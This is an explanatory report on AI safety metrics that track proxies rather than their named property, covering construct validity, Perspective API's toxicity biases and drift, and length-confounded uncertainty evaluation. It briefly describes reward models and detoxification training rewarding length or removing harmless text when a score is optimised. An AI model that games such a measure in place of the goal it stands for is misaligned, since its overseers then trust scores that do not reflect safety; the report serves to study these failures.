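# Safety-relevant AI metrics that measure something other than what they claim

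## What does it mean for a metric to measure the wrong thing?

A safety metric is a rule that turns an AI system's behaviour or internal state into a number, which people read as evidence about how safe the system is. A toxicity classifier, for instance, scores a paragraph between 0 and 1. When testers try to make a model produce forbidden content, the attack success rate is the share of attempts they count as successful. Companies publish such numbers when they release a model, and researchers use them to decide whether a new method works. Lawmakers have begun to use them too. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measurement to Meaning* that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks (standard sets of test items with a scoring rule) as indicators for classifying a model's systemic risk.

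In several well-documented cases, scores on a safety metric tracked something other than safety, such as answer length or the model's general ability. Such a metric can be free of bugs and give the same result on every run, yet carry almost no information about the property it is named after.

### From a property to a number

Researchers cannot observe toxicity or honesty directly, the way they can count the words in a text. Psychologists call such a property a construct, and their examples include anxiety and intelligence. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes a construct as a postulated attribute of people that is assumed to show up in their test performance. In AI research, the attribute belongs to models or to the texts they produce. To put a number on a construct, researchers have to choose a concrete procedure to stand for it, called its operationalisation.

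*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), a paper on AI evaluation as a problem of social-science measurement, describes the steps for measuring text that demeans social groups. The initial concept covers every group and every sense of "demean", so the researchers first have to narrow it. They might choose women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and look for certain linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. Next they build an instrument, perhaps a team of annotators who follow written guidelines to count the patterns in each output, plus a rule for adding up the counts. They then apply the instrument to a sample of outputs to get a number. Any of these steps can leave out part of what the researchers meant to measure. For example, the definition is at fault if its list of patterns omits common slurs, even if the annotators count carefully.

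*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. In GSM8K, a widely used mathematics test, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one. The claim is whatever someone concludes from the results about the model's reasoning. A wrong answer might come from weak reasoning, but it might also come from misreading the question or an arithmetic mistake.

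A proxy is something easy to observe that people measure in place of something hard to observe, because the two usually go together. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses the textbook example of income as a proxy for socioeconomic status, which works tolerably for many people but badly for a medical student or a retired judge. Safety researchers often stack one proxy on another by turning "safety" into a set of prompts and then reducing the model's replies to a single score. Every measurement of a construct needs proxies, so using one doesn't make a metric flawed. The metric becomes misleading when the proxy diverges from the construct in the setting where people rely on the score.

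A metric's name gives little help in spotting whether it measures the wrong thing. Solanke (2026) catalogued 195 safety benchmarks in *AISafetyBenchExplorer* and found that the same label often covers quite different procedures. In one benchmark, "safety score" means that the model leaked no forbidden information. In another it is an equally weighted measure of personalised safety, and in a third it is a weighted measure of medical safety.

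### Noise, invalidity and Goodhart's law

People use "bad metric" for faults that need different remedies. The simplest fault is noise. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate it with a ruler. Each reading of a person's height is the true height plus an error:

ĥₙ = h + εₙ

A noisy metric has low reliability, which means that repeating the measurement gives a different result. If the errors average out to zero, taking more readings helps because their mean approaches the true height h.

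Now suppose the heights come from dating profiles. Jacobs and Wallach cite research showing that both men and women overstate their height there, and that men do it more often and by more. Averaging a million profiles would give a very stable figure that was still too high, especially for men. Self-reported height reflects actual height but also, it seems, the wish to impress. A metric that follows a proxy in this way is invalid, and more data only shrinks the error bars around the wrong value. High reliability is therefore less reassuring than it looks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, notes that a benchmark can produce consistent scores without capturing much of what it is meant to measure.

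Goodhart's law is popularly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), which quotes this wording, examines when the law holds in a very simple model, M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G the goal and ξ the discrepancy between them. If the discrepancies follow a normal distribution, the law is very weak, and choosing options with a high M still tends to bring a higher G. If they follow a power-law distribution with a thicker tail than the goal's, extreme discrepancies dominate the highest values of M, and among those options a higher M goes with a lower G. A measure that works well in ordinary cases can therefore become harmful when someone tries hard to maximize it.

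An invalid metric can be hard to distinguish from a Goodhart failure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of models trained to score the quality of answers, offers a hypothetical case. Suppose informative answers tend to be both longer and better. A scoring model may then learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and anyone who selects answers by its score gets longer answers that are no better. The flaw was in the metric before anyone optimised for it, and optimisation made it more harmful. A metric is invalid if it misleads even when nobody is trying to raise the score. This report is about invalid metrics, so noise and optimisation matter mainly where they hide or expose such a flaw.

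### What counts as evidence of validity

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the intended construct. Cronbach and Meehl illustrate how such evidence accumulates with a hypothetical test, X. Its scores correlate at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough if the test is only used to predict sweaty palms. But anyone who claims that X measures proneness to anxiety should consider other explanations. For example, X might measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat more over exams. In the example, further studies find that X correlates at .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at .68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. The ambition explanation fits these results badly,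 so it is fairly safe to reject it. Much of the later work on AI metrics also tests alternative explanations of a score, but there the evidence often supports the alternative.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, require two kinds of evidence that a metric measures what it claims to. Convergent validity is agreement between the metric and other, independent measures of the same construct. Discriminant validity is weaker agreement between the metric and measures of different constructs. Testers easily forget discriminant validity, because a high correlation looks like success. Campbell and Fiske's example is a test of "social intelligence" from the 1930s. Its sense-of-humour subtest correlated at only .30 and .31 with two other social subtests, but at .48 with the comprehension subtest of a general mental alertness test.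 They concluded from figures like these that the data did not support social intelligence as a separate dimension. The full grid of traits and methods they proposed for such comparisons is discussed later, with the question of whether safety benchmarks measure general ability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts the approach to 56 AI benchmarks.

Campbell and Fiske (1959) defined reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. Two toxicity classifiers trained on the same human labels can therefore agree closely without adding much evidence that either one measures toxicity, because they may share the same mistake.

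All of this evidence bears on a particular use of a score. As Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of a system that solves International Math Olympiad problems accurately. The same score is reasonable evidence that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but much weaker evidence that it reasons like a human expert. They note that not every theorist accepts this view of validity, but professional bodies for educational and psychological testing endorse it. Wallach and colleagues stress that, as a result, evidence gathered in one context does not carry over to another, so anyone who uses a metric in a new context has to check it again. "Invalid metric" is therefore shorthand for a metric that is invalid for some stated use.

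### Two statistics and an invented danger score

Studies of AI metrics rely heavily on two statistics. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Spearman correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 (reversed) to +1 (identical). An invented example shows how both work and how both can make a useless metric look good.

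Suppose a company sells a "danger score" for texts, but the score is just the word count. The company tests it on six texts, of which the top three are harmful, and asks human readers to rank them all from most to least dangerous.

| Text | Danger score (words) | Readers' danger rank |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb-making guide | 400 | 1 |
| Plan for a fraud | 300 | 2 |
| Threat to a neighbour | 150 | 3 |
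| Complaint to a landlord | 200 | 4 |
| Weather report | 60 | 5 |
| Birthday greeting | 30 | 6 |

The AUROC is the fraction of pairs of one harmful and one harmless text in which the harmful text has the higher score. This holds for eight of the nine pairs (the exception is the threat, which is shorter than the complaint), so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. For the Spearman correlation, the texts are also ranked by score, and d is the difference between each text's two ranks. The ranks differ only for the threat and the complaint, by one place each, so Σd² = 2. With n = 6 texts, the formula 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)) gives 1 − 12/210, or 0.94. Both results look excellent, and the score is also perfectly reliable, since counting the words again always gives the same answer.

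A sceptic then replaces the three harmless texts with long ones: a bread recipe of 250 words, a court ruling of 350 and a museum guide of 500. The readers rank these fourth, fifth and sixth for danger. The harmful text scores higher in only three of the nine pairs, so the AUROC drops to 0.33, which is worse than guessing. The Spearman correlation drops to −0.26.

In the company's original test, length was a confounder, a feature that varied together with danger and could produce the score in its place. The sceptic has built a decorrelated test set, in which length and danger no longer vary together. Adding a thousand more texts of the original kind would have made the 0.89 more precise without revealing the confounder. The company could fairly reply that its customers' harmless texts really are short and that the score works for them. It still could not claim that the score measures danger,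 and its defence would fail once a customer wrote a long, harmless email.

The flaw in this example is easier to spot than it would be in many real metrics, because anyone who reads the code will see that it counts words. Many real metrics come from trained neural networks, and a network trained on the first six texts (or on six million like them) might learn to rely on length without anyone writing that rule. Its makers could believe they had built a danger detector.

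### How rarely developers check

Bean and colleagues give the broadest picture of current practice. They searched 46,114 articles from six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, and 29 expert reviewers coded the 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. About 22% of these articles did not define the phenomenon they meant to measure. The paper classes 47.8% of the definitions in the rest as contested, though the raw counts in its appendix (225 contested, 203 widely agreed) would put the share slightly above half. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. While 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity, only 35.2% compared their results with another benchmark for a similar phenomenon, a fairly minimal convergent check.

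The coding behind these figures was only moderately consistent. On the 46 papers that two reviewers coded, their agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the benchmarks test abilities and have little to do with safety, with alignment accounting for 8.1% of them. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Still, the gaps are far too wide for coding disagreements to explain, and the reviewers single out alignment benchmarks as often targeting contested notions such as "harmlessness".

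Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) coded 210 safety benchmarks for *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They found that 170 (81%) test only predefined, known risks, for example with a fixed list of jailbreak prompts. Pass or fail rates are the main or only result for 166 (79%), so a mildly rude reply and a working set of weapon instructions can each count as one failure. Only 79 (38%) tie their definitions or proxies to an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Yu and colleagues ask readers to treat the exact counts as indicative because they coded the benchmarks by hand.

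A poorly validated metric can still be valid. A benchmark may track harmlessness well, through good judgement or luck, even if its makers never defined the term, and a benchmark with an impeccable definition may track answer length instead. The following sections therefore count a case as a documented failure only if someone has stated what the metric measures, someone has named a specific proxy that it follows instead, and an experiment has separated the two, for instance by changing the proxy while leaving the construct alone. This rule excludes plausible suspicions that nobody has tested. It also favours proxies that are easy to manipulate, such as length and layout, and there may well be subtler ones that no experimenter has yet managed to separate from the property the metric is meant to measure.

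## Do toxicity scores measure toxicity?

Perspective API is probably the best-documented case of a safety metric that tracks proxies, partly because its makers published so much about it. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in February 2017 as a free online service that rates comments for toxicity, and will close it on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to evolving AI capabilities and reduced demand for a standalone tool. For much of its existence, Perspective was the standard way to score a language model's output for toxicity.

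### What the score is and how it spread

Jigsaw's Perspective API gives a short text a score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. The score estimates how likely readers are to see the text that way, so a text that scores 0.9 is more likely to be seen as toxic than one that scores 0.6, but it isn't necessarily nastier. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic, which hardly any real collection of comments is. A score of 0.7 therefore need not mean that 70% of readers would object. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz, 2024) treats the score as roughly the share of users who would call the text toxic, which is convenient but too literal.

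To train the system, Jigsaw paired comments from sites such as Wikipedia and the New York Times with labels from human raters, and a neural network learned to predict the labels from the text. The network had no information about who was speaking, to whom, or what came before. The labels were also flawed because, according to Hartmann and colleagues, the instructions let raters label a comment toxic if it was either rude or likely to drive people away, while the public definition requires both. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes the later version, a single model for many languages.

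Jigsaw built Perspective for comment sections. Researchers came to use it on language models mainly through RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark of about 100,000 sentence openings from the web that Gehman and colleagues released in 2020. A model continues each opening 25 times, and Perspective scores the continuations. Researchers report the average of each opening's highest score, and the share of openings with at least one continuation scoring above 0.5. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, of which 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 to filter their training data. Perspective was free, fast and associated with Google, and once enough papers had used it, researchers needed it to compare new results with earlier ones.

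### Identity words

In August 2017, someone typed a series of "I am a ..." sentences into Perspective. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (Jiang and Vosoughi, 2020) lists the scores, some of which are below.

| Sentence | Toxicity score |
|---|---|
| I am a man | 0.20 |
| I am a woman | 0.42 |
| I am a gay man | 0.57 |
| I am a white man | 0.66 |
| I am a black man | 0.80 |
| I am a black woman | 0.85 |
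| I am a gay black woman | 0.87 |

None of these sentences is rude. They differ only in their identity words, so those words must cause the differences in score.

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017), by researchers at Jigsaw, traces the bias against identity terms to the training data. In 127,820 labelled comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, the word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In the paper's test data, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If that rate holds throughout, about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005), six times the overall rate. A network trained to predict labels from words will do well on such data by treating "gay" as a sign of toxicity. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a training page for developers, adds that the labels were correct.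 Most comments with identity terms really were toxic, and there were too few harmless ones for the model to learn that the terms are neutral.

Dixon and colleagues then tested this explanation by changing the training data. They added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected words harmlessly, enough to bring the toxic share for each word down to the average. As a control, they trained another model with 4,620 random passages. To compare the models they built a decorrelated test set of 77,000 sentences by slotting identity words into toxic and harmless templates, such as "I hate all ..." and "I am ...". For each word t they took the gap between its false positive rate (the share of harmless sentences that the model flags) and the overall rate, and added up the gaps:

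Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

The sum fell by 29% with the targeted passages and rose by 5% with the random ones. Over-representation in toxic comments was therefore a cause of the bias, but the repair was partial, since 71% of the sum remained. On the ordinary test set, the AUROC was 0.960 before the repair and 0.959 after it, so that metric alone gave no reason to prefer the repaired model.

Word counts don't fully explain the scores, however. "Black" was only slightly more common in toxic Wikipedia comments (0.7%) than in all comments (0.6%), yet "I am a black man" scored well above "I am a gay man". The commercial model also learned from other sites, where the word may have appeared more often in toxic comments, and "black" has many uses that have nothing to do with people.

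Jigsaw did improve the model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which proposed standard fact sheets for AI models, compares version 1 of the toxicity classifier with version 5 and shows that the poor results for "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual" had largely disappeared. When Jiang and Vosoughi repeated the queries in 2020, they also saw clear improvement on these sentences, but still found false alarms in other common uses.

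### Dialect

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that markers of African American English correlated with toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets. They traced this to annotators who were insensitive to differences in dialect. Models trained on the data learned the same bias, and were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English "offensive" as other tweets. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of Twitter data and found systematic racial bias in those classifiers too. More data from the same annotators would not fix this, because they would mislabel the new tweets in the same way, and a test set with their labels would give higher scores to models that share their bias.

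Most of this evidence concerns classifiers that researchers trained themselves. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), from DeepMind, compares Perspective's scores with human ratings more directly. The team gave a language model tweets in African American English and in white-aligned English to continue. By Perspective's scores, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 was 0.72 for the first group and 0.59 for the second. Human raters saw practically no difference, with average toxicity of 0.11 and 0.10. These ratings don't support the gap in Perspective's scores, though the two measures aren't quite the same (one concerns the worst of 25 continuations, the other an average) and the raters judged only 100 samples per group.

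### Swearing

In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) asked 17,280 Americans to rate the toxicity of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, with five people rating each comment. Their ratings correlated with Perspective's toxicity scores at only 0.39. Participants judged about half of the comments with scores above 0.9 to be toxic.

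The team then hand-coded 100 of the comments whose toxicity Perspective had most overrated and found that 82% contained profanity that participants did not consider toxic. Perspective gave "Holy shit, you are perfect!" a score of 0.83, while every participant called it not at all toxic. Among 100 comments whose toxicity Perspective had most underrated, 39% were attacks on minorities, women or LGBTQ+ people. Small spelling changes could also change scores a great deal. Joining a swear word to the words next to it lowered one text's score from 0.93 to 0.21.

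The 82% describes the worst errors, so it doesn't mean that Perspective misjudges 82% of comments with swearing. Kumar and colleagues also deliberately picked borderline comments, which lowers the correlation, and they counted a comment as harmless if its median rating was "slightly toxic". An earlier experiment by Gröndahl and colleagues, described in *Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023), avoids these problems. When they inserted a swear word into "You are great", the score rose from 0.03 to 0.82. Some readers may find the version with the swear word a little rude, but most would not.

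### German

Toxicity scores can depend on the language a text is written in. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2024) scored 2.7 million tweets from 11 European countries and found a median toxicity of 0.075 in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, compared with 0.023 in the other countries. People in those three countries might simply be ruder on Twitter, so the study also machine-translated 1.2 million German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English. Their median score fell from 0.132 to 0.012.

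Insults lost in translation don't seem to explain German's higher scores. Translating Italian tweets into English left their scores almost unchanged, but translating them into German again produced higher scores. Summaries of Wikipedia articles, which are rarely abusive, also scored higher in German than in English.

The bias matters in practice even though most of these scores are low, because it grows towards the top of the scale. In a sample of 10,000 tweets, a moderator who deleted everything above 0.7 would have removed ten times as many tweets in the German original as in the English translation. Nobody outside Jigsaw knows the cause. More than a tenth of the German scores were one of a few values, identical to eight decimal places, which looks like a technical fault. Nogara and colleagues searched for words or characters that would explain these values and found none.

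### Training a model to score well

In 2021, Welbl and colleagues tested what happens when developers train a model to lower a metric that is partly wrong. Their model had 1.4 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. They removed training documents with high Perspective scores, keeping only 22% of the documents in the strictest version. They also used a second classifier to discard suspicious outputs, and steered the model away from toxic text as it wrote. For harmless openings, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations would be scored as toxic fell from 0.44 to 0.01 when they combined strict filtering of the training data with filtering of the outputs.

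Human raters agreed that toxicity had fallen, and their average ratings largely tracked Perspective's across versions of the model. This supports the metric, which picks up large differences between models.

The classifier did much worse on the text that remained after the strongest detoxification measures, when most of the continuations that still scored above 0.75 were false alarms. Of the outputs above 0.5 from the model with the strictest training filter, 30.2% contained the word "gay". This can happen even if the classifier stays the same. Suppose 100 outputs score high, of which 80 are toxic and 20 are harmless. If detoxification removes 76 of the toxic ones and none of the harmless ones, 20 of the 24 remaining high scores are wrong. Lowering the score further would then mostly mean removing harmless text, including text about gay people.

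Toxicity filtering made the model worse at predicting text in general, but its predictions worsened more for text about actresses than for text about actors, and more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in white-aligned English.

### When the instrument changes

Jigsaw kept retraining Perspective, usually for good reasons, such as covering new slurs or reducing known biases. This caused instrument drift, meaning that the same text could get a different score because the model had changed. Jigsaw announced updates on a mailing list but warned that it could not announce every one.

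Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored old texts to measure how a toxicity API's scores change over time. The number of RealToxicityPrompts prompts scored as toxic fell from 21,744 in 2020 to 11,676 in February 2023, although the text was the same. They then rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a large public benchmark that adds new models over time and had kept each model's scores from when it was tested. The main toxicity figure changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. One OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd.

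The model's share of toxic outputs fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%, but it gained 12 places because many models had similar scores. The least toxic models hardly moved. Rescoring had a more worrying effect on a detoxification method that its developers had published only months earlier. The method's average worst-case score dropped from 33.2% to 23.6%. If a newer paper compared fresh scores with the old ones, a careless reader could easily mistake this drop for progress.

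Drift is a failure of reliability, and the newer scores may well have been more valid than the older ones. But drift makes the date of scoring a confounder whenever researchers compare a new model with published numbers. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend a remedy that takes little effort. Benchmark maintainers can keep a fixed set of texts, score it again whenever they add a model, and rescore all the old models if the set's scores change.

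### The case for Perspective

Park and Rudzicz (2022), in *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus*, cite an overall AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99 from Jigsaw's documentation. On sentences with swapped identity words, the AUROC was between 0.96 and 1.0 for every English term, which they take as a sign that the evaluation is unbiased.

An AUROC for one identity only compares sentences about that identity with each other. Suppose a harmless sentence with "gay" scores 0.6 and a toxic one 0.9, while a harmless sentence with "tall" scores 0.1 and a toxic one 0.4. The toxic sentence scores higher in each pair, so both AUROCs are a perfect 1. Yet a moderator who removes everything above 0.5 deletes the harmless sentence about gay people and keeps the toxic one about tall people. If we pool the four sentences, the AUROC drops to 0.75. Dixon and colleagues had warned of this problem, using a simulated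 model with an AUROC of 0.93 for each of three groups and 0.79 for all of them together.

Jigsaw later used better measures. One, described in conference slides from Data Council, compares the scores of harmless comments about a group with those of toxic comments about everything else, which shows whether the group's scores are too high overall. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, 2019) added a large test set of real comments, which was important because templates cover little of what people write. However, none of these tests was about swearing or German.

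A second defence is that other classifiers agree. Habibi and colleagues report that on tweets, Perspective's scores correlate strongly with those of the open-source classifier Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation service. If the correlation with Detoxify were 0.85, how much could we infer from it about toxicity?

It depends on what the two have in common. Think of each score as the sum of three independent parts: actual toxicity, an error that both classifiers share (such as extra points for swearing), and an error of its own. Let t be toxicity's share of the variance in each score, and b the share of the common error. Then

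correlation between the two classifiers = t + b

correlation of either classifier with toxicity = √t

If the classifiers have no error in common, t is 0.85 and each classifier's correlation with toxicity is 0.92. But if b is 0.70, t is only 0.15 and the correlation is 0.39. The agreement between the classifiers is 0.85 in both cases, so we can't use it to distinguish them.

There is good reason to think that b is large here. Hartmann and colleagues note that Detoxify was trained on data from three public competitions that Jigsaw organised, and according to its documentation, it rates profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent. OpenAI's service would be better evidence if its makers trained it on independent labels. Habibi and colleagues mainly want to know whether their results depend on the choice of classifier, and the comparison is reasonable for that purpose. The human ratings are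 much stronger evidence of validity, but they are mixed. DeepMind's raters broadly confirmed the averages for whole models, while Kumar's participants often disagreed about single comments.

I think the best defence of the classifier is that it was intended to help human moderators. Its fact sheet in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* recommends that use and rules out fully automated moderation. A moderator who reads the highest-scoring comments first loses a few seconds on each false alarm. Researchers who use the score to grade language models have nobody to catch the errors, and they apply it to machine-written text, which Jigsaw had not trained it to score.

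### What comes after Perspective

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that Perspective was never fit for the central role it came to play. They question even the definition of toxicity as a text's tendency to drive people away, citing an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds. If toxic content keeps some readers engaged, that tendency isn't a fixed property of a text. They also note that developers filtered training data with Perspective and evaluators then graded the finished models with it, so a model that had inherited Perspective's errors would score well. They have released its scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can still study it after the shutdown.

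This position paper openly acknowledges its bias. Jigsaw published its training data and its own failures, which made Perspective unusually easy to criticise, so the paper warns against concluding that Perspective was worse than closed competitors. It also reports that Perspective did very poorly at detecting hate speech in realistic tests but still beat the academic models.

The replacements have problems of their own. Detoxify carries on Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service can change behind an unchanging name, which invites the same drift. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two language models built to screen content, take a written policy as part of their input. This makes the definition explicit, but every user can write a different one, so two papers that report "toxicity" may not be measuring the same thing. (Language models that grade replies to harmful requests raise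 further questions, which belong with jailbreak success rates.)

Direct comparisons of Perspective with language models are scarce and old. Piedras and colleagues wrote 250 examples meant to expose Perspective's weaknesses, mostly veiled insults and harassment without swear words. They tested Perspective on these examples, along with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which was given a few worked cases in the prompt. On the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, GPT-3 reached 0.61 and Perspective 0.08. The researchers had kept many of the examples because Perspective missed them, so the comparison was hardly fair. On 1,000 tweets from an existing hate-speech benchmark, GPT-3 scored 0.52 and Perspective 0.48.

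GPT-3 also tended to classify swearing as toxic. Of 18 harmless examples with swear words, Perspective flagged all 18 and GPT-3 flagged 83%. Models have improved a lot since then, so this result is weak evidence about current ones. Jigsaw lists research showing that small classifiers trained to imitate large language models often have hidden identity-based bias, which is a reason to repeat the identity-word tests on any replacement for Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues did not run such tests on the replacements they discuss.

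## Do uncertainty scores show what a model does not know?

An uncertainty score is supposed to show how likely a model's answer is to be wrong, so that a system can decline to answer or pass the question to a person. These scores are harder to check than toxicity scores, which people can check by reading the text, because nobody can observe a model's uncertainty directly. Researchers instead test whether answers with high uncertainty scores are wrong more often.

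To test an uncertainty method on a language model, researchers have the model answer a set of questions and use the method to score each answer. A correctness function labels each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer. The researchers then compute the AUROC, which measures how reliably right answers get lower uncertainty scores than wrong ones. The result depends heavily on the labels, and several well-known papers took theirs from a rule that counts matching words.

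### Two length biases that agree

A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each one a probability. The simplest uncertainty score is the negative log-probability of the whole answer:

U = −Σᵢ log p(tokenᵢ | question, earlier tokens)

Probabilities never exceed 1, so no term in the sum is negative and an extra token can only raise the score. A twenty-word answer will usually look more uncertain than a two-word answer, even if the model is confident of every word. Perplexity, a common alternative, uses the average per token instead of the sum.

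Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, starts from several answers to the same question. A second model groups the answers that mean the same thing, and p(c) is the total probability of group c:

SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

The result is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing and 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings. The basic version computes p(c) from the probabilities of whole answers, which depend on length, so the result can also depend partly on length.

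The word-counting rule in many of these tests was ROUGE-L, which dates from 2004 and was meant for grading summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has k words, the answer m and the reference n, the usual version of the score is

ROUGE-L = 2k / (m + n)

The answer counts as right if its score reaches a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5. Long answers score lower because m is in the denominator. With a one-word reference and a threshold of 0.3, a correct six-word answer scores 2/7, or about 0.29, and counts as wrong.

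Here are five invented answers from a model that gives every word a probability of 0.8, so each word adds 0.22 to the uncertainty score. The threshold is 0.3.

| Answer | Reference | Uncertainty | ROUGE-L | Label | Actually right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | 0.22 | 1.00 | right | yes |
| 14 May 1879 | 14 March 1879 | 0.67 | 0.67 | right | no |
| The largest planet is Saturn | Jupiter | 1.12 | 0.00 | wrong | no |
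| The chemical element with the symbol Fe is iron | Iron | 2.01 | 0.20 | wrong | yes |
| The author of the novel Emma was the English writer Jane Austen | Jane Austen | 2.68 | 0.29 | wrong | yes |

ROUGE-L labels the first two answers right and the other three wrong. The log-probability gives the first two lower uncertainty than the others, so its AUROC is 1. When the answers are labeled by the facts, only two of the six pairs of a right and a wrong answer are in the correct order, and its AUROC is 0.33. The perplexity is 1.25 for all five answers, so its AUROC is 0.5 with either set of labels if ties count half. The ROUGE-L test therefore ranks the log-probability above perplexity, although the log-probability does worse on the facts.

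### When labelling errors change the ranking

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, proved when such labelling errors matter. Let a be the share of answers labelled right that really are right, b the share labelled wrong that really are wrong, and A the true AUROC. If the errors have nothing to do with the uncertainty score, the expression in the proof simplifies to

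measured AUROC − 0.5 = (a + b − 1)(A − 0.5)

With a and b both at 0.9, a method with a true AUROC of 0.80 scores 0.74, and one with 0.70 scores 0.66. Every method's distance from 0.5 shrinks by the same factor. Labelling errors of this kind therefore make good methods look worse, but with enough questions they don't change the ranking, as long as a + b is greater than 1.

The formula fails if the correctness function's errors correlate with the uncertainty score. A method's AUROC will be too high if it gives low uncertainty scores to answers that the correctness function wrongly accepts, and too low if it gives them high scores. This can change how methods rank, and testing on more questions won't fix it. The same problem arises whenever something biases both the uncertainty score and the correctness function. For instance, rare words might raise a model's uncertainty and also reduce an answer's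 overlap with the reference.

Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods with seven correctness functions, on four question datasets and four models of about seven billion parameters. The ranking of the methods changed with the correctness function. Answer length alone, included as a trivial baseline, was competitive when the correctness labels came from word overlap or from the similarity of text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). It came last when an LLM judge labelled the answers.

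Four people also checked each of 450 answers, and the LLM judges agreed with them most closely. The prompt told the models to answer in a complete sentence, which is a hard case for ROUGE-L because reference answers are often only a few words long. But the prompt came from an influential 2024 paper on semantic entropy, so it wasn't designed to make ROUGE-L fail.

### How far the scores fell

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tests six methods of detecting hallucinations (fluent but false statements) against labels from ROUGE-L and from an LLM judge, GPT-4o mini. The answers came from two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. In the worst case, the AUROC of perplexity on Mistral's answers to questions from Google searches fell from 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels to 0.584 with the judge's. The paper reports this as a drop of 45.9%, but that is relative to the lower score, and the drop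 from the original score is 31%. Since chance is 0.5, it may be more informative to say that perplexity lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

Averaged over three datasets, all six methods did worse for Mistral under the LLM judge, but three did better for Llama. Semantic entropy was fairly stable, going from 0.751 to 0.760 for Llama and from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral. The paper's conclusion that performance drops steeply across all methods is therefore too strong. A shared length bias also doesn't explain all of the results, because the reported correlation between perplexity and answer length is negative for Mistral (−0.42), whereas the mechanism in the invented example requires a positive one.

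In a separate experiment, the researchers isolated the effect of length more cleanly by duplicating sentences in Mistral's answers, which made the answers longer without changing their factual content. On the Google questions, the AUROC with ROUGE-L labels rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and 0.964 after four, even though no method had become better at recognising false answers.

When people checked 200 answers, their agreement with the LLM judge was 0.72, but their agreement with ROUGE-L was only 0.14. The sample deliberately included many cases where the judge and ROUGE-L disagreed, so 0.14 understates how well ROUGE-L does on ordinary answers. Without a fixed threshold, ROUGE-L's scores matched the judge's labels better than the scores of four other automatic measures did. Much of the problem seems to come from converting the scores into right-or-wrong labels.

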